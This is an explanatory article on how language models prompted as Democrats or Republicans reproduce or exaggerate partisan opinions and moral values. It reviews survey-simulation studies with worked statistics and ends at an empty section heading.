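# Language models' simulations of partisans' values and their tendency to caricature

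## Simulated partisans and what counts as a caricature

Since the early 2020s, researchers in political science and computer science have used language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, as stand-ins for survey respondents. They tell a model that it is, say, a Republican from Ohio, ask it a pollster's question, and treat the reply as they would a real Republican's. The result is a simulated partisan. A partisan is anyone who identifies with a political party, which in most of this research means the US Democrats or Republicans. Real interviews cost money and take time, so even a rough substitute would help someone who wants to test a questionnaire, or guess how people will react to a message, before paying for a proper survey.

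Simulated partisans may be caricatures. Real Democrats disagree with each other about a good deal, and many hold an opinion or two that is more common among Republicans. A model that has learned about the parties from text, much of it by people arguing about politics, could easily produce Democrats and Republicans who are more uniform and more consistently partisan than real ones. The basic question is how simulated partisans differ from the people they stand for. People also tend to explain their own side's acts by love of its members and the other side's acts by hatred, a bias psychologists call motive attribution asymmetry. A further question is whether a value learner, meaning a system that infers what people want from what they do, say or write, picks up that bias along with the values.

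### How a prompt becomes a respondent

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Change the text and the probabilities change. A persona prompt exploits this: it is text that tells the model whom to answer as. A short one might run:

> You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio and a strong Republican. Should the government regulate banks less or more than it does now? Answer with one number from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more).

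The next token is now very likely to be a digit. The model might put 35% on "2", 25% on "3" and smaller amounts on the rest. The researcher can draw one digit at random in those proportions as the woman's answer, or record all seven probabilities. The researcher then does the same for the next profile, perhaps a 30-year-old man from Oregon who leans Democratic, and so on for hundreds or thousands of profiles. The resulting set of answers is called a silicon sample. The profiles often come from a real survey, one for each respondent, so the silicon sample has the same mix of ages, races and parties as the human one. Researchers often put each question in a separate prompt, in which case only the persona text carries over from one answer to the next.

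In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the persona prompts in 47 earlier papers and found three common ways of assigning the role: a direct order ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person description ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and an interview in which earlier questions and answers establish who is speaking. Persona prompts also vary in length, from a party label to a life story of several paragraphs.

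The model matters as much as the prompt, and the main divide is between base models and chat models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the difference. Developers first train a base model to predict how documents such as books, news articles and forum threads continue. Predicting the next post in a forum argument takes some grasp of the people arguing, including what they want and how they write, so the model learns to write like many different people. Developers then turn it into a chat model by training it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting it until the Assistant's replies are helpful, accurate and otherwise to their liking. In Marks and colleagues' view, this further training mostly refines one of the many characters the base model could already produce.

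If they are right, a chat model that answers as a Democrat may be giving the Assistant's impression of a Democrat. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, suggest that answering through this single character could remove much of the variety in the answers. They also mention the possibility that further training makes all of a model's output less varied, without any character being involved. They leave open which explanation is correct.

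A base model continues documents and can't be relied on to follow instructions, so the researcher writes the opening of an interview in which the participant has already said that she is a Democrat, and the model supplies her next answer. A chat model just gets an instruction. Comparisons of the two therefore tend to vary the prompt as well as the training, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes to any difference.

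### Answering, predicting and describing

Suppose 70% of a party's supporters favour some policy. If a researcher asks a model to answer as one of those supporters, no single reply is right or wrong, but out of a hundred simulated supporters, about seventy should be in favour and about thirty against. If the researcher asks what share of the party's supporters favour the policy, one reply is enough, and the right answer is 70%. If the researcher asks for a description of the party, "they favour the policy" is a fair answer.

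A model could do well at some of this and badly at the rest. Suppose a model always gives the likeliest answer for the persona. Its description of the party is fine, and it may well state the 70% figure correctly when asked. But when it simulates a hundred supporters, all of them are in favour instead of seventy.

Grief-Albert and colleagues call answering as a person "emulation" and predicting a group's answers "estimation", and they argue that researchers who disagree about whether simulation works have often been measuring different tasks. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, make much the same distinction. They get a group's opinions from a model by reading the probabilities of the answer letters, having the model write out a sequence of thirty answers, or having it state the percentages. They measure error as half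 the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and the model's. In the example above, the hundred unanimous supporters are off by 30 points on each of the two answers, so the error is 30 points, while the stated figure of 70% has an error of zero. Their "knowledge-to-simulation gap" is the percentage by which the error grows when the model writes out answers instead of stating percentages.

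The tasks are hard to tell apart in practice, partly because of how people word their prompts. One example persona prompt from Meister and colleagues is "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." A model could reasonably read this as a request for one Democrat's answer or for the view typical of Democrats.

Describing a party differs from the other two tasks because a description aims to pick out what sets a group apart. Someone explaining Republicans to a foreigner wouldn't start with the many things they and Democrats agree on. That emphasis on differences is sensible in a description, but it damages a survey sample, where shared opinions count as much as distinctive ones.

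### Four distortions

A simulation can be wrong without being a caricature. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) sets two conditions for caricature. The portrayal must individuate, meaning that it is recognisable as its subject and nobody else, and it must exaggerate the features that make the subject recognisable. A portrayal that is wrong in every respect fails the first condition. A simulated Democrat who merely answers differently from a simulated average person fails the second, because real Democrats also differ from the average person. A stereotype is a generalisation about a group, whereas a caricature is a particular portrayal that may or may not draw on one.

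The exaggeration in survey answers can take several forms, and sociologists who study real publics have long known that one form can occur without the others. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, treat the spread of opinion, the links between opinions and the differences between groups as separate dimensions with separate measures. They warn that the difference between two groups' averages does not show how opinions are distributed within each group.

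An invented survey item shows why that matters. Answers run from 1 to 7, and the two parties have the same number of supporters. Real supporters of one party average 3 and those of the other average 5, so the party gap (the difference between the averages) is 2. The within-party spread (the standard deviation, which measures how far supporters typically fall from their own party's average) is 1.5 in each party.

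How much of the disagreement in this public does party account for? The overall average is 4, and each party's average lies 1 point from it, so the variance between the parties is 1² = 1. The variance within them is 1.5² = 2.25. Party therefore explains 1 / (1 + 2.25), or 31% of the total. In general, with a gap of $d$ and a within-party standard deviation of $s$, the share is

$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{(d/2)^2+s^2}.$$

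Suppose a model now produces simulated supporters who average 2.5 and 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.75 within each party. The gap between the parties has grown by half, the spread within each has shrunk by half, and party now explains 80% of the variance. The table shows the effect of each change separately.

| Supporters | Party averages | Within-party standard deviation | Variance explained by party |
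|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 3 and 5 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Simulated, wider gap only | 2.5 and 5.5 | 1.5 | 50% |
| Simulated, narrower spread only | 3 and 5 | 0.75 | 64% |
| Simulated, both | 2.5 and 5.5 | 0.75 | 80% |

Halving the spread within each party raises the variance explained by party more here than widening the gap between the parties does. In the row with the halved spread, the average supporter of each party is exactly as moderate as in real life, but party explains twice as much variance as it should because supporters of the same party are too alike. A high figure for variance explained therefore doesn't prove that the simulated partisans are extreme.

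A researcher who looked only at the public as a whole would miss nearly all of this. The overall average is 4 in every row, and the overall standard deviation is 1.80 for the real public and 1.68 for the most distorted one. But the two parties overlap far less. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, about a quarter of real supporters sit on the other party's side of the midpoint, compared with about 2% in the last row.

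Constraint is how closely a person's answers to different questions are related. Coppock and Green (2022) quote the political scientist Philip Converse's classic definition, which is how well one could predict a person's further opinions after learning one of them, for example their view on bank regulation from their view on abortion. Constraint can change while the gap and the spread stay the same. Suppose a hundred Democrats' answers to the second of two unrelated questions were reordered so that whoever scored highest on the first question also scored highest on the second, and so on down the list. Both averages and both standard deviations would stay the same, but each answer would now predict the other. DiMaggio and colleagues describe the reverse case, a public in which everyone takes an extreme position on every issue but picks the side by flipping a coin. Opinion on each issue is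 almost as divided as possible, but constraint is zero.

Constraint must be measured carefully because issues that correlate with party also tend to correlate with each other. *Partisans without Constraint* (Baldassarri and Gelman, 2008) therefore separates the correlation of an issue with party from the correlation of one issue with another. Suppose two items like the invented one are scored in the same partisan direction, and the answers to them are unrelated within each party. Across the whole public they will still correlate, at 0.31 among the real supporters and at 0.80 among the most distorted simulated ones. These correlations equal the shares of variance that party explains. If the answers also correlate at 0.5 within each party, the figure for the real public rises from 0.31 to 0.65. A high correlation between issues can thus come from a wide gap between the parties, a narrow spread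 within them, or supporters of the same party whose opinions on different issues go together, and distinguishing these requires examining the answers within each party.

Overuse of distinctive traits shows up mainly in writing. Suppose someone asks a simulated Republican for advice on buying a laptop and gets a paragraph about the flag and the Second Amendment. Some Republicans may say each of those things, but the answer is distorted because it says so much about them on a subject that doesn't call for it. Cheng and colleagues therefore define exaggeration by weighing what is characteristic of the persona against what is characteristic of the topic. The same model might still answer flawlessly on the seven-point scale.

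Simulations can also err in the opposite direction, by placing the parties too close together or spreading each party's supporters too widely, but "caricature" is the wrong word for these errors.

### Why the comparison needs people, preferably two samples of them

Identifying a caricature requires comparing simulated answers with what real supporters say to the same question, ideally at about the same time. Simulated averages of 2 and 6 might be accurate, since the real parties are very far apart on some questions. Grief-Albert and colleagues point out that their human answers date from 2019, while their models were trained on text from as late as 2024 and 2025, and that it is unclear which period's opinions such a model reproduces. Some apparent exaggeration could therefore reflect real changes in opinion since 2019.

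Even a perfect simulation would not match a human sample exactly, because two samples of real people also differ. Suppose a survey puts the invented item to 100 supporters of each party. The gap it finds between the parties has a standard error of about 0.2, so a second survey of the same size could easily find a gap 0.3 points larger or smaller. If the human gap is 2, a simulated gap of 2.3 may therefore reflect only sampling error, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a simulated gap of 3.

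A second human sample shows how much of a simulation's error could be due to chance. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) splits its respondents at random into two halves and measures how far one half differs from the other. It calls this difference the human floor, the error that a perfect simulator would still make. The floor matters most for measures that add up many absolute differences, such as the mismatch between two tables of correlations, because chance errors accumulate in them instead of cancelling. Without the floor, a reader can only compare the simulation's error with zero, which a fresh sample of real people wouldn't reach either.

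## The first simulated survey samples of Democrats and Republicans

In the *Supplementary Materials* to *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues describe the first large test of simulated survey samples, which they named "silicon samples". They mainly used GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI released in 2020. They concluded that, for US politics at least, researchers could confidently use such samples to explore hypotheses before paying for human respondents.

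They started from a common complaint about language models, which is that the models absorb the biases of the people who wrote their training text. Most discussions treat this as one overall slant. Argyle and colleagues argue that GPT-3 has many slants, because it learned from many kinds of people, and that a suitable backstory makes it answer with the biases of one particular kind. They call the extent to which this works "algorithmic fidelity": the degree to which ideas, attitudes and social circumstances are related in the model's output as they are in real groups of people. The claim is only about groups, and they don't expect GPT-3 to reproduce any given individual's answers. They set four criteria for it:

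- Readers can't tell the generated answers from human ones (a "social science Turing test").
- Readers of the answers can work out key facts in the backstory, such as the writer's party ("backward continuity").
- The answers follow naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content ("forward continuity").
- Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the answers as they do in human data ("pattern correspondence").

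None of these criteria has a numerical threshold. Argyle and colleagues ask for repeated support across several datasets, measures and groups, so two readers could disagree about whether the same correlation shows that GPT-3 met them.

GPT-3's training text doesn't contain a representative mix of Americans, and silicon sampling is meant to get round this. Let $V$ be a vote and $B$ a backstory. Then

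$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

The researchers take $P(B)$, the probability of each backstory, from a representative survey, because GPT-3 would otherwise weight backstories by how often such people appear in its training text. They use GPT-3 only for $P(V\mid B)$, the chance that a person with a given backstory votes a certain way. The simulation's accuracy then depends on whether GPT-3 gets that conditional probability right.

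### Four words about each party

An earlier survey, "Pigeonholing Partisans", had asked Americans for four words that describe Republicans and four that describe Democrats. Argyle and colleagues took the 2,107 respondents who had also given their party, ethnicity, gender, income and age, and wrote a first-person backstory for each. One begins, "Ideologically, I describe myself as conservative. Politically, I am a strong Republican." The text ends where the speaker is about to list four words for one of the parties, and GPT-3 fills in the list. For that Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist". For an extremely liberal Hispanic Democrat, it described Republicans as "ignorant", "racist", "misogynist" and "homophobic".

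After dropping unusable answers, the researchers had 3,592 human lists and 4,083 from GPT-3. They hired 2,873 people to judge the lists. Each judge rated eight lists for content, without knowing where they came from, and then guessed whether each of eight more came from a person or a computer.

The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They rated 38.6% of the human lists and 39.9% of GPT-3's as extreme. Personality traits appeared in 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's. Social groups appeared somewhat more often in GPT-3's lists.

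Most of the errors don't look like caricature. Caricature should make a writer's party easier to guess, but judges guessed correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, with 33% expected by chance. Argyle and colleagues also compared how positive the human and GPT-3 lists were about each party within seven ideological groups. Only two of the fourteen comparisons show a clear difference. Simulated liberals were about 10 percentage points less positive about Democrats than real liberals were, and simulated people in the ideological middle were about 9 points more positive about Democrats than their real counterparts. The closest result to caricature was that judges were 14 points more likely to find lists about Republicans extreme when they came from simulated extreme liberals rather than real ones, but the standard error was 8 points, so the difference could easily be chance.

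Four words give a judge little evidence, and one who can't identify a computer from "liberal, young, female, poor" might do so easily from a paragraph. Nobody asked the judges whether the simulated Republicans, taken together, were as varied as the real ones, so the lists could be too uniform even if each one would pass as human.

### Votes, and the links between answers

For their next test, Argyle and colleagues used the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of American voters. They built each backstory from up to ten of a respondent's answers, including race, age, church attendance, ideology and party, and ended it with an unfinished sentence about whom the person voted for. They then recorded the probability the model assigned to each candidate's name.

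GPT-3's average probability of voting Republican was close to the share of ANES respondents who reported doing so. For Mitt Romney in 2012, GPT-3's average was 0.391 and the respondents' share was 0.404. For Donald Trump, the figures were 0.432 and 0.477 in 2016, and 0.472 and 0.412 in 2020. The researchers also counted any probability above one half as a Republican vote and compared it with the respondent's reported vote. The two matched for 85% of respondents in 2012, 87% in 2016 and 89% in 2020. The 2020 result is the most impressive because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019.

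Much of this success comes from knowing the person's party. Agreement was 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but almost any method that knew their party could have predicted their votes. Agreement was between 74% and 82% for weak partisans. For independents who leaned to neither party, it was 59%, 62% and 53%, where a coin flip would give about 50%. When the researchers removed both party and ideology from the 2016 backstories, the other eight items together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone, so GPT-3 was using several of them in combination.

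Using a 50% cutoff to turn the probabilities into votes also discards information. GPT-3 gave a 26-year-old weak Republican from Arkansas a 77% chance of having voted for Trump. After the cutoff, he counts as a Trump voter, as would anyone else with the same backstory.

The last of the three tests concerned the relationships between answers. Argyle and colleagues used the 2016 ANES to write mock interviews with every question but one already answered, and had GPT-3 supply the missing answer. They measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (one answer doesn't help predict the other) to 1 (one answer determines the other). On average, it was only 0.026 higher in the human data than in GPT-3's, which they call a "stunning correspondence".

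That average flatters GPT-3 a little, because overstated and understated links cancel out. The individual differences run from −0.17 to 0.24. The link between party and vote was 0.47 among real respondents and 0.37 in the simulation, so here too GPT-3's partisans were less predictable than real ones. (The items are mostly demographics and habits, and so reveal little about whether opinions on separate issues line up too neatly.)

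The supplement also has a table of plain averages for this test, and some are far from the real ones. About half of the simulated voters chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, compared with about a tenth of the real voters. About 80% of the simulated respondents were men, and almost none had a graduate degree, though about a fifth of the real respondents did. So GPT-3 could reproduce many of the links between answers while getting their overall frequencies badly wrong.

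### ChatGPT and the feeling thermometer

A year later Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, reported a much less encouraging test. They gave ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo, a chat model, a different kind of question, the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), with 50 as neutral. The gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other one is a standard measure of affective polarization, which is hostility between parties rather than disagreement about policy.

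Bisbee and colleagues wrote a persona prompt for each of 7,530 people who took the ANES in 2016 or 2020. Each prompt gave the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The researchers had ChatGPT answer as each person and rate sixteen groups thirty times each, for a total of about 3.6 million ratings.

ChatGPT did well on the overall averages. It ranked the groups in roughly the right order, and each of its averages fell within one standard deviation of the human one. That is a lenient standard because real people's ratings vary a lot. ChatGPT's ratings varied only about 40% as much. For some groups of partisans, its averages were off by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats in particular rated liberals higher, and conservatives lower, than real Democrats did.

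The effect on a research plan is easy to work out. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether affective polarization has risen since 2012, when the average gap between partisans' ratings of the two parties was 47.4 points. The number of people needed depends on the true change $\delta$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$. For a 99% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

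$$n\approx\left(\frac{(1.96+2.33)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

Bisbee and colleagues did the calculation with figures from the ANES, ChatGPT, and Falcon-40B-Instruct, an open-source chat model. Each gap in this table is the 2012 figure plus the change that the source implies.

| Source of the ratings | Gap between own and other party | Standard deviation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real respondents, 2016 and 2020 | 55.2 | 31.4 | 299 |
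| ChatGPT 3.5 | 59.9 | 16.1 | 33 |
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 29.9 | 19.9 | 26 |

ChatGPT's partisans are only about 5 points more polarized than real ones on this measure, but their standard deviation is about half what it should be. The narrow spread accounts for more of the drop from 299 people to 33 than the wider gap does. It cuts the number needed by a factor of 3.8, and the wider gap cuts it by a further factor of 2.6. A researcher who trusted ChatGPT and recruited 33 people would detect the real change less than a third of the time. This weakens the case for using simulated samples to plan human studies, which is one of the uses Argyle and colleagues had recommended.

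Falcon's typical simulated partisan was cooler toward its own party and warmer toward the other than real respondents were. Almost the same persona text led to mild exaggeration in one model, while in Falcon the gap between feelings toward the two parties was barely half its real size, so it is hard to blame the persona text alone. Responses varied too little in both models, but the researchers averaged up to ten of Falcon's answers for each persona, which itself reduces variation.

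### Relationships, prompts and months

Political scientists mostly want to know how opinions differ between groups of people, and they often use regression to measure this. A regression coefficient is the difference in ratings associated with a trait, such as being older, among people who are alike in every other recorded respect. Bisbee and colleagues ran the same regressions on the real and the simulated ratings. For 48% of the coefficients, the two results differed by more than chance would explain, and in 32% of those cases (about 15% of all coefficients) the simulated coefficient had the opposite sign from the real one.

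Older Americans tend to be cooler toward the Democratic Party, but they are also more likely to be married and conservative. After the regression controlled for these and other characteristics, age made no difference to real people's ratings of the Democrats in 2016, and older people were if anything slightly warmer in 2020. ChatGPT's older personas stayed cooler toward the Democrats even with the same controls. The model had reproduced the overall association between age and party, but not the relationship that remains when other characteristics are held fixed. Its coefficients for ideology were closest to the human ones, while party affected its ratings too strongly.

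Party was also the most influential detail in the prompts. A prompt with only the political details was about as accurate as the full one, while a prompt with only the demographic details was far worse at guessing feelings about the parties and other politically charged groups. When the researchers ran a simpler prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model, the coldest ratings had become warmer. The two runs still resembled each other across all personas, but within each party, a persona's April rating was essentially uncorrelated with its July one, so very little about a persona apart from party had a stable effect on its answers.

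Reviewers suggested another change to the wording. People overestimate how extreme their opponents are, and a prompt that begins "You are a Republican" might elicit a description of someone else, with the same bias. When Bisbee and colleagues tried "I am" instead, the simulated partisans became less polarized, and the extra hostility toward the other side's ideologues disappeared. But the sample became less accurate overall, with the typical error growing for every group except liberals and Muslims.

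Because of this instability, they moved a striking early result out of the main paper. In the April data, the simulated gap between feelings toward Democrats and toward Republicans had been about 6.5 times the human one, but later runs and other prompts gave weaker and less consistent results. The ratio was also fragile because it averages how many times larger each person's simulated gap is than their real one. For a person who rates both parties almost the same, even a modest simulated gap is many times the real one.

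### Why the two results are compatible

Only some types of question can reveal that a simulation's answers have too narrow a spread. In a two-way vote, if a share $p$ of a group votes Republican, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a simulation that gets the vote share right must also get the spread right. On a feeling thermometer, a simulation can match a group's average rating and still get the spread wrong. Argyle and colleagues' vote test could therefore hardly have revealed the narrow spread that is the most obvious problem in Bisbee and colleagues' data.

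Cramér's V measures the strength of an association but not its direction. If older people lean Republican in the survey and Democratic by the same amount in the simulation, V is identical in both, and the test counts this as a perfect match. A regression coefficient would show the reversal because it has a sign. V also compares only two answers at a time, so it leaves out the adjustment for other characteristics that went wrong in the age example.

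Two points also favour GPT-3. With thousands of respondents, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to matter, so the finding that 48% of coefficients differ sounds somewhat worse than it is, although the reversed signs are harder to excuse. ChatGPT's training as a chat model may also explain some of the narrow spread, though the questions and prompts differed too.

Argyle and colleagues found that a model given a person's party can reproduce how groups of Americans lean on familiar political questions, and Bisbee and colleagues found the same. Argyle and colleagues took this as grounds for using silicon samples to plan research. Bisbee and colleagues checked the quantities that a research plan needs and found them wrong, and their later work is more convincing on whether silicon samples can be used this way.

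### What later tests found

GPT-3 and ChatGPT 3.5 are several generations old, so their error rates do not indicate those of current models. Newer models may not have fixed the problems, however. Bisbee and colleagues repeated part of their test with GPT-4 and found no clear improvement.

*In Silico Sociology* (Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans, 2024) reports one of the better results for simulation. Its model was trained on text that ended in 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic, yet it reproduced most of the partisan splits over COVID-19. The model can't have memorised polls about the pandemic, so the splits must have followed to a large extent from what Democrats and Republicans were already writing about other things. This is stronger evidence than a correct guess about a vote, which can nearly be predicted from the party label alone. However, the result concerns the direction of the splits, and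 a model that doubled the size of every gap would do just as well.

The least favourable recent evidence comes from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has an obvious interest in finding that simulations can't replace them. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports four tests by the company of "digital twins", the market research industry's term for simulated respondents. It also reports where the simulations succeeded, and its findings fit the academic work well enough to take seriously.

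The early tests gave models profiles of real survey respondents. GPT-4o-mini came within about 4 points of the real figure for approval of President Trump. On a less familiar question about housing and zoning, it got the most popular answer wrong, and almost none of its simulated people said they didn't know. Adding voting history, another political opinion and a newer model, GPT-5, improved accuracy on some questions and reduced it on others. A third test, with GPT-5.2 and 52 questions mostly outside politics, was off by an average of 14.5 percentage points per answer option.

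For the fourth test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best system they could. They took 1,000 people from census data and used about 15,000 earlier interviews to estimate each one's party, ideology, 2024 vote and other attitudes. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each person was to give each answer. The average error over sixteen questions was 6.6 points. The error was 1.8 points for voting intentions in the congressional elections and 2.1 for approval of Trump, about what a second real poll of that size would give. It was 12.8 points for whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela, which happened after the model's training. Having GPT-5.4 reason step by step about each persona before answering helped, but increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 only reduced the error from 6.8 points to 6.7.

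The errors within parties were about twice as large, at 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. They were also the opposite of caricature, since the simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough, the simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough, and both were too close to an even split. These errors partly cancelled out in the national totals, so a client who looked only at the totals would have seen little sign of them.

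Differences in method, not just newer models, may explain why simulated partisans went from exaggerated to blurred. GPT-5.4 gave probabilities for each person instead of answering as that person. How Morris and colleagues built the simulated people may matter even more. They used separate statistical models to estimate each person's party, ideology and past vote from demographics and location. If the system drew those traits independently, it would produce far too many Democrats who were conservative or had voted for Trump, and a language model would be right to give middling answers for such flawed profiles. Bisbee and colleagues avoided this problem by taking party and ideology from the same real respondent.

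## Stereotyped moral values and issue positions in people and in models

As early as 1972, psychologists were asking partisans to fill in a questionnaire as a typical member of one side would, much as researchers now prompt language models to answer as partisans. Studies like this provide a standard for judging models. If people exaggerate political differences when they answer as someone else, a model that exaggerates by the same amount may just be reproducing what people wrote.

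### How people answer as a typical liberal or conservative

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, used this method to study moral values. Their questionnaire measures five kinds of moral concern, called moral foundations: care (protecting others from harm), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity, which covers disgust and ideas of sanctity. On six-point scales, people rate how relevant various considerations are to deciding whether something is right or wrong in half of the questions, and how much they agree with statements such as "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" in the other half. American liberals tend to score higher than conservatives on care and fairness and lower on the other three.

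The participants were 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a psychology research website. Of these, 1,174 called themselves liberal, 538 moderate and 500 conservative. Each half of the questionnaire came in three versions, to be answered as oneself, as a typical liberal or as a typical conservative. Each participant filled in four of these six forms, drawn at random.

On average, people guessed the direction of the difference between liberals and conservatives correctly for all five moral foundations but exaggerated its size every time. Across all the comparisons, including some with a nationally representative survey of 1,001 people, the average guessed gap was 1.41 points and the average real gap was 0.57. The guessed gap between "typical" liberals and conservatives was even larger than the real gap between people who placed themselves at the two ends of the political scale, which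 was 0.98 points.

The table shows the gaps among the website's participants, averaged over the two halves of the questionnaire.

| Foundation | Group that scores higher | Real gap | Real gap between extremes | Liberals' guess | Moderates' guess | Conservatives' guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Liberals | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Fairness | Liberals | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
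| Loyalty | Conservatives | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Authority | Conservatives | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Purity | Conservatives | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Liberals exaggerated most, and their largest errors were in underestimating how much conservatives value care and fairness. They were off by an average of 0.98 standard deviations, compared with 0.48 for moderates and 0.34 for conservatives themselves. On questions about how relevant harm is to moral decisions, participants across the political spectrum put the typical conservative at 2.46, whereas real conservatives averaged 3.43 and extreme conservatives 3.23.

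People also exaggerated their own side's values. Liberals overestimated other liberals' concern for care and fairness. They underestimated liberals' concern for loyalty, authority and purity by 0.62 standard deviations, while conservatives underestimated it by 0.46. Conservatives overestimated their own side's concern for those three values by 0.34.

These errors make it hard to attribute the exaggeration to hostility alone. Someone who only wanted to think badly of opponents should be fairly accurate about their own side, and moderates should have little reason to exaggerate. Graham and colleagues suggest that people can easily think of allies more extreme than themselves and may like to see themselves as different from the typical member of their group.

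Visitors to a psychology website aren't a representative sample, and its conservatives may know more liberals than most conservatives do, which could explain some of their greater accuracy. But the guesses look no better against the national survey, where the real gaps on the questions both samples answered were even smaller, at 0.46 points on average. A more basic problem is that the word "typical" is ambiguous. A participant might take it to mean the average conservative or the person who best illustrates conservatism, and the second reading makes exaggeration more likely. Persona prompts can have the same ambiguity.

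### Models answer the moral questionnaire

*Moral Mimicry* (Simmons, 2022) was an early test of whether language models associate the same values with liberals and conservatives as people do. It used three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families and OPT-30B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt described a situation, specified a liberal or conservative identity, and said whether the act was moral or immoral. The model then wrote a justification of about 50 words. Combining 3,000 situations with two identities and two verdicts gave 12,000 prompts.

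Simmons measured the justifications with three published dictionaries that link words to moral foundations, and calculated what share of the moral vocabulary belonged to each foundation. Five foundations, four models and three dictionaries gave 60 comparisons between the liberal and conservative versions. In 49, the difference was in the direction that research on people would predict, and the 11 exceptions were all smaller than one percentage point. (The 60 results aren't independent, because all three dictionaries scored the same text.)

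The models therefore associated roughly the right values with each label. But Simmons had no justifications of the same acts by real liberals and conservatives for comparison, so the experiment can't establish whether the models exaggerated the difference. How much liberals and conservatives differ in moral vocabulary is also uncertain, since a later replication of the original research on people found smaller differences.

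Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, measured the size of the difference. They gave the moral foundations questionnaire to GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an open model with few safety restrictions. The models answered in three ways: with no identity, from the perspective of someone with a liberal or conservative ideology, and as characters with short life stories. The fourteen life stories for each side were based on survey data about the traits most common among liberals and conservatives. One conservative character is a 61-year-old Protestant who owns a hardware store in small-town Iowa.

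Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' human comparison data come from the same 2,212 people whose guesses Graham and colleagues studied, so the next table compares both the models' role-play and people's guesses with the same real answers. It pools the four models. Some plus and minus signs in Smith-Vaniz and colleagues' published table conflict with its other columns, so the figures here use the signs that make the columns agree.

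| Foundation | Real gap | Gap guessed by people | Models told an ideology | Models given a life story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Fairness | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Loyalty | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Authority | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Purity | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

Models told only a person's ideology exaggerated the differences between liberals and conservatives on loyalty, authority and purity about as much as people did, but they understated the differences on care and fairness. People imagine conservatives as much less caring than they are, whereas the simulated conservatives scored higher on care than real conservatives, which left almost no gap between them and the simulated liberals. Liberals' beliefs about conservatives were least accurate on care and fairness, so if models answered as liberals imagine conservatives, they should have greatly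 exaggerated these differences.

A tendency to agree with statements could explain part of this pattern. When the models answered without an assigned identity, they scored higher than both real liberals and real conservatives on every foundation, and their answers differed clearly from those of simulated conservatives only on fairness. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' default moral reasoning somewhat resembles their idea of conservatism. But a respondent who agrees with nearly everything will look conservative on loyalty, authority and purity, and will also score high on care and fairness, as the simulated conservatives did. Simulated liberals, with fewer high scores, would then differ from them widely on the first three foundations and narrowly on the other two.

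The human and model scores may also come from different questions. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues describe giving the models only the agreement statements, but the human gaps implied by their results match the average of both halves of the questionnaire. On the agreement statements alone, the human gaps were 0.5 for loyalty, 1.2 for authority and 1.4 for purity. Compared with those gaps, models told only an ideology exaggerated the difference substantially for loyalty, moderately for authority and hardly at all for purity.

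Life stories made the gaps on loyalty, authority and purity too large for this mismatch to explain. Simulated conservatives with life stories scored about 1.4 points higher than real conservatives on both authority and purity. However, the characters weren't a fair sample of their side. An older, rural, Protestant shopkeeper may well value authority more than the average conservative visitor to a psychology website, and two of the "liberals" live in Singapore and Vancouver. A fair test would compare each character with real people who share its traits. Still, the results show that adding biographical detail doesn't reliably make a simulated partisan more moderate, and it may make one more extreme if the details are all typical of one side.

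### Why real differences get exaggerated

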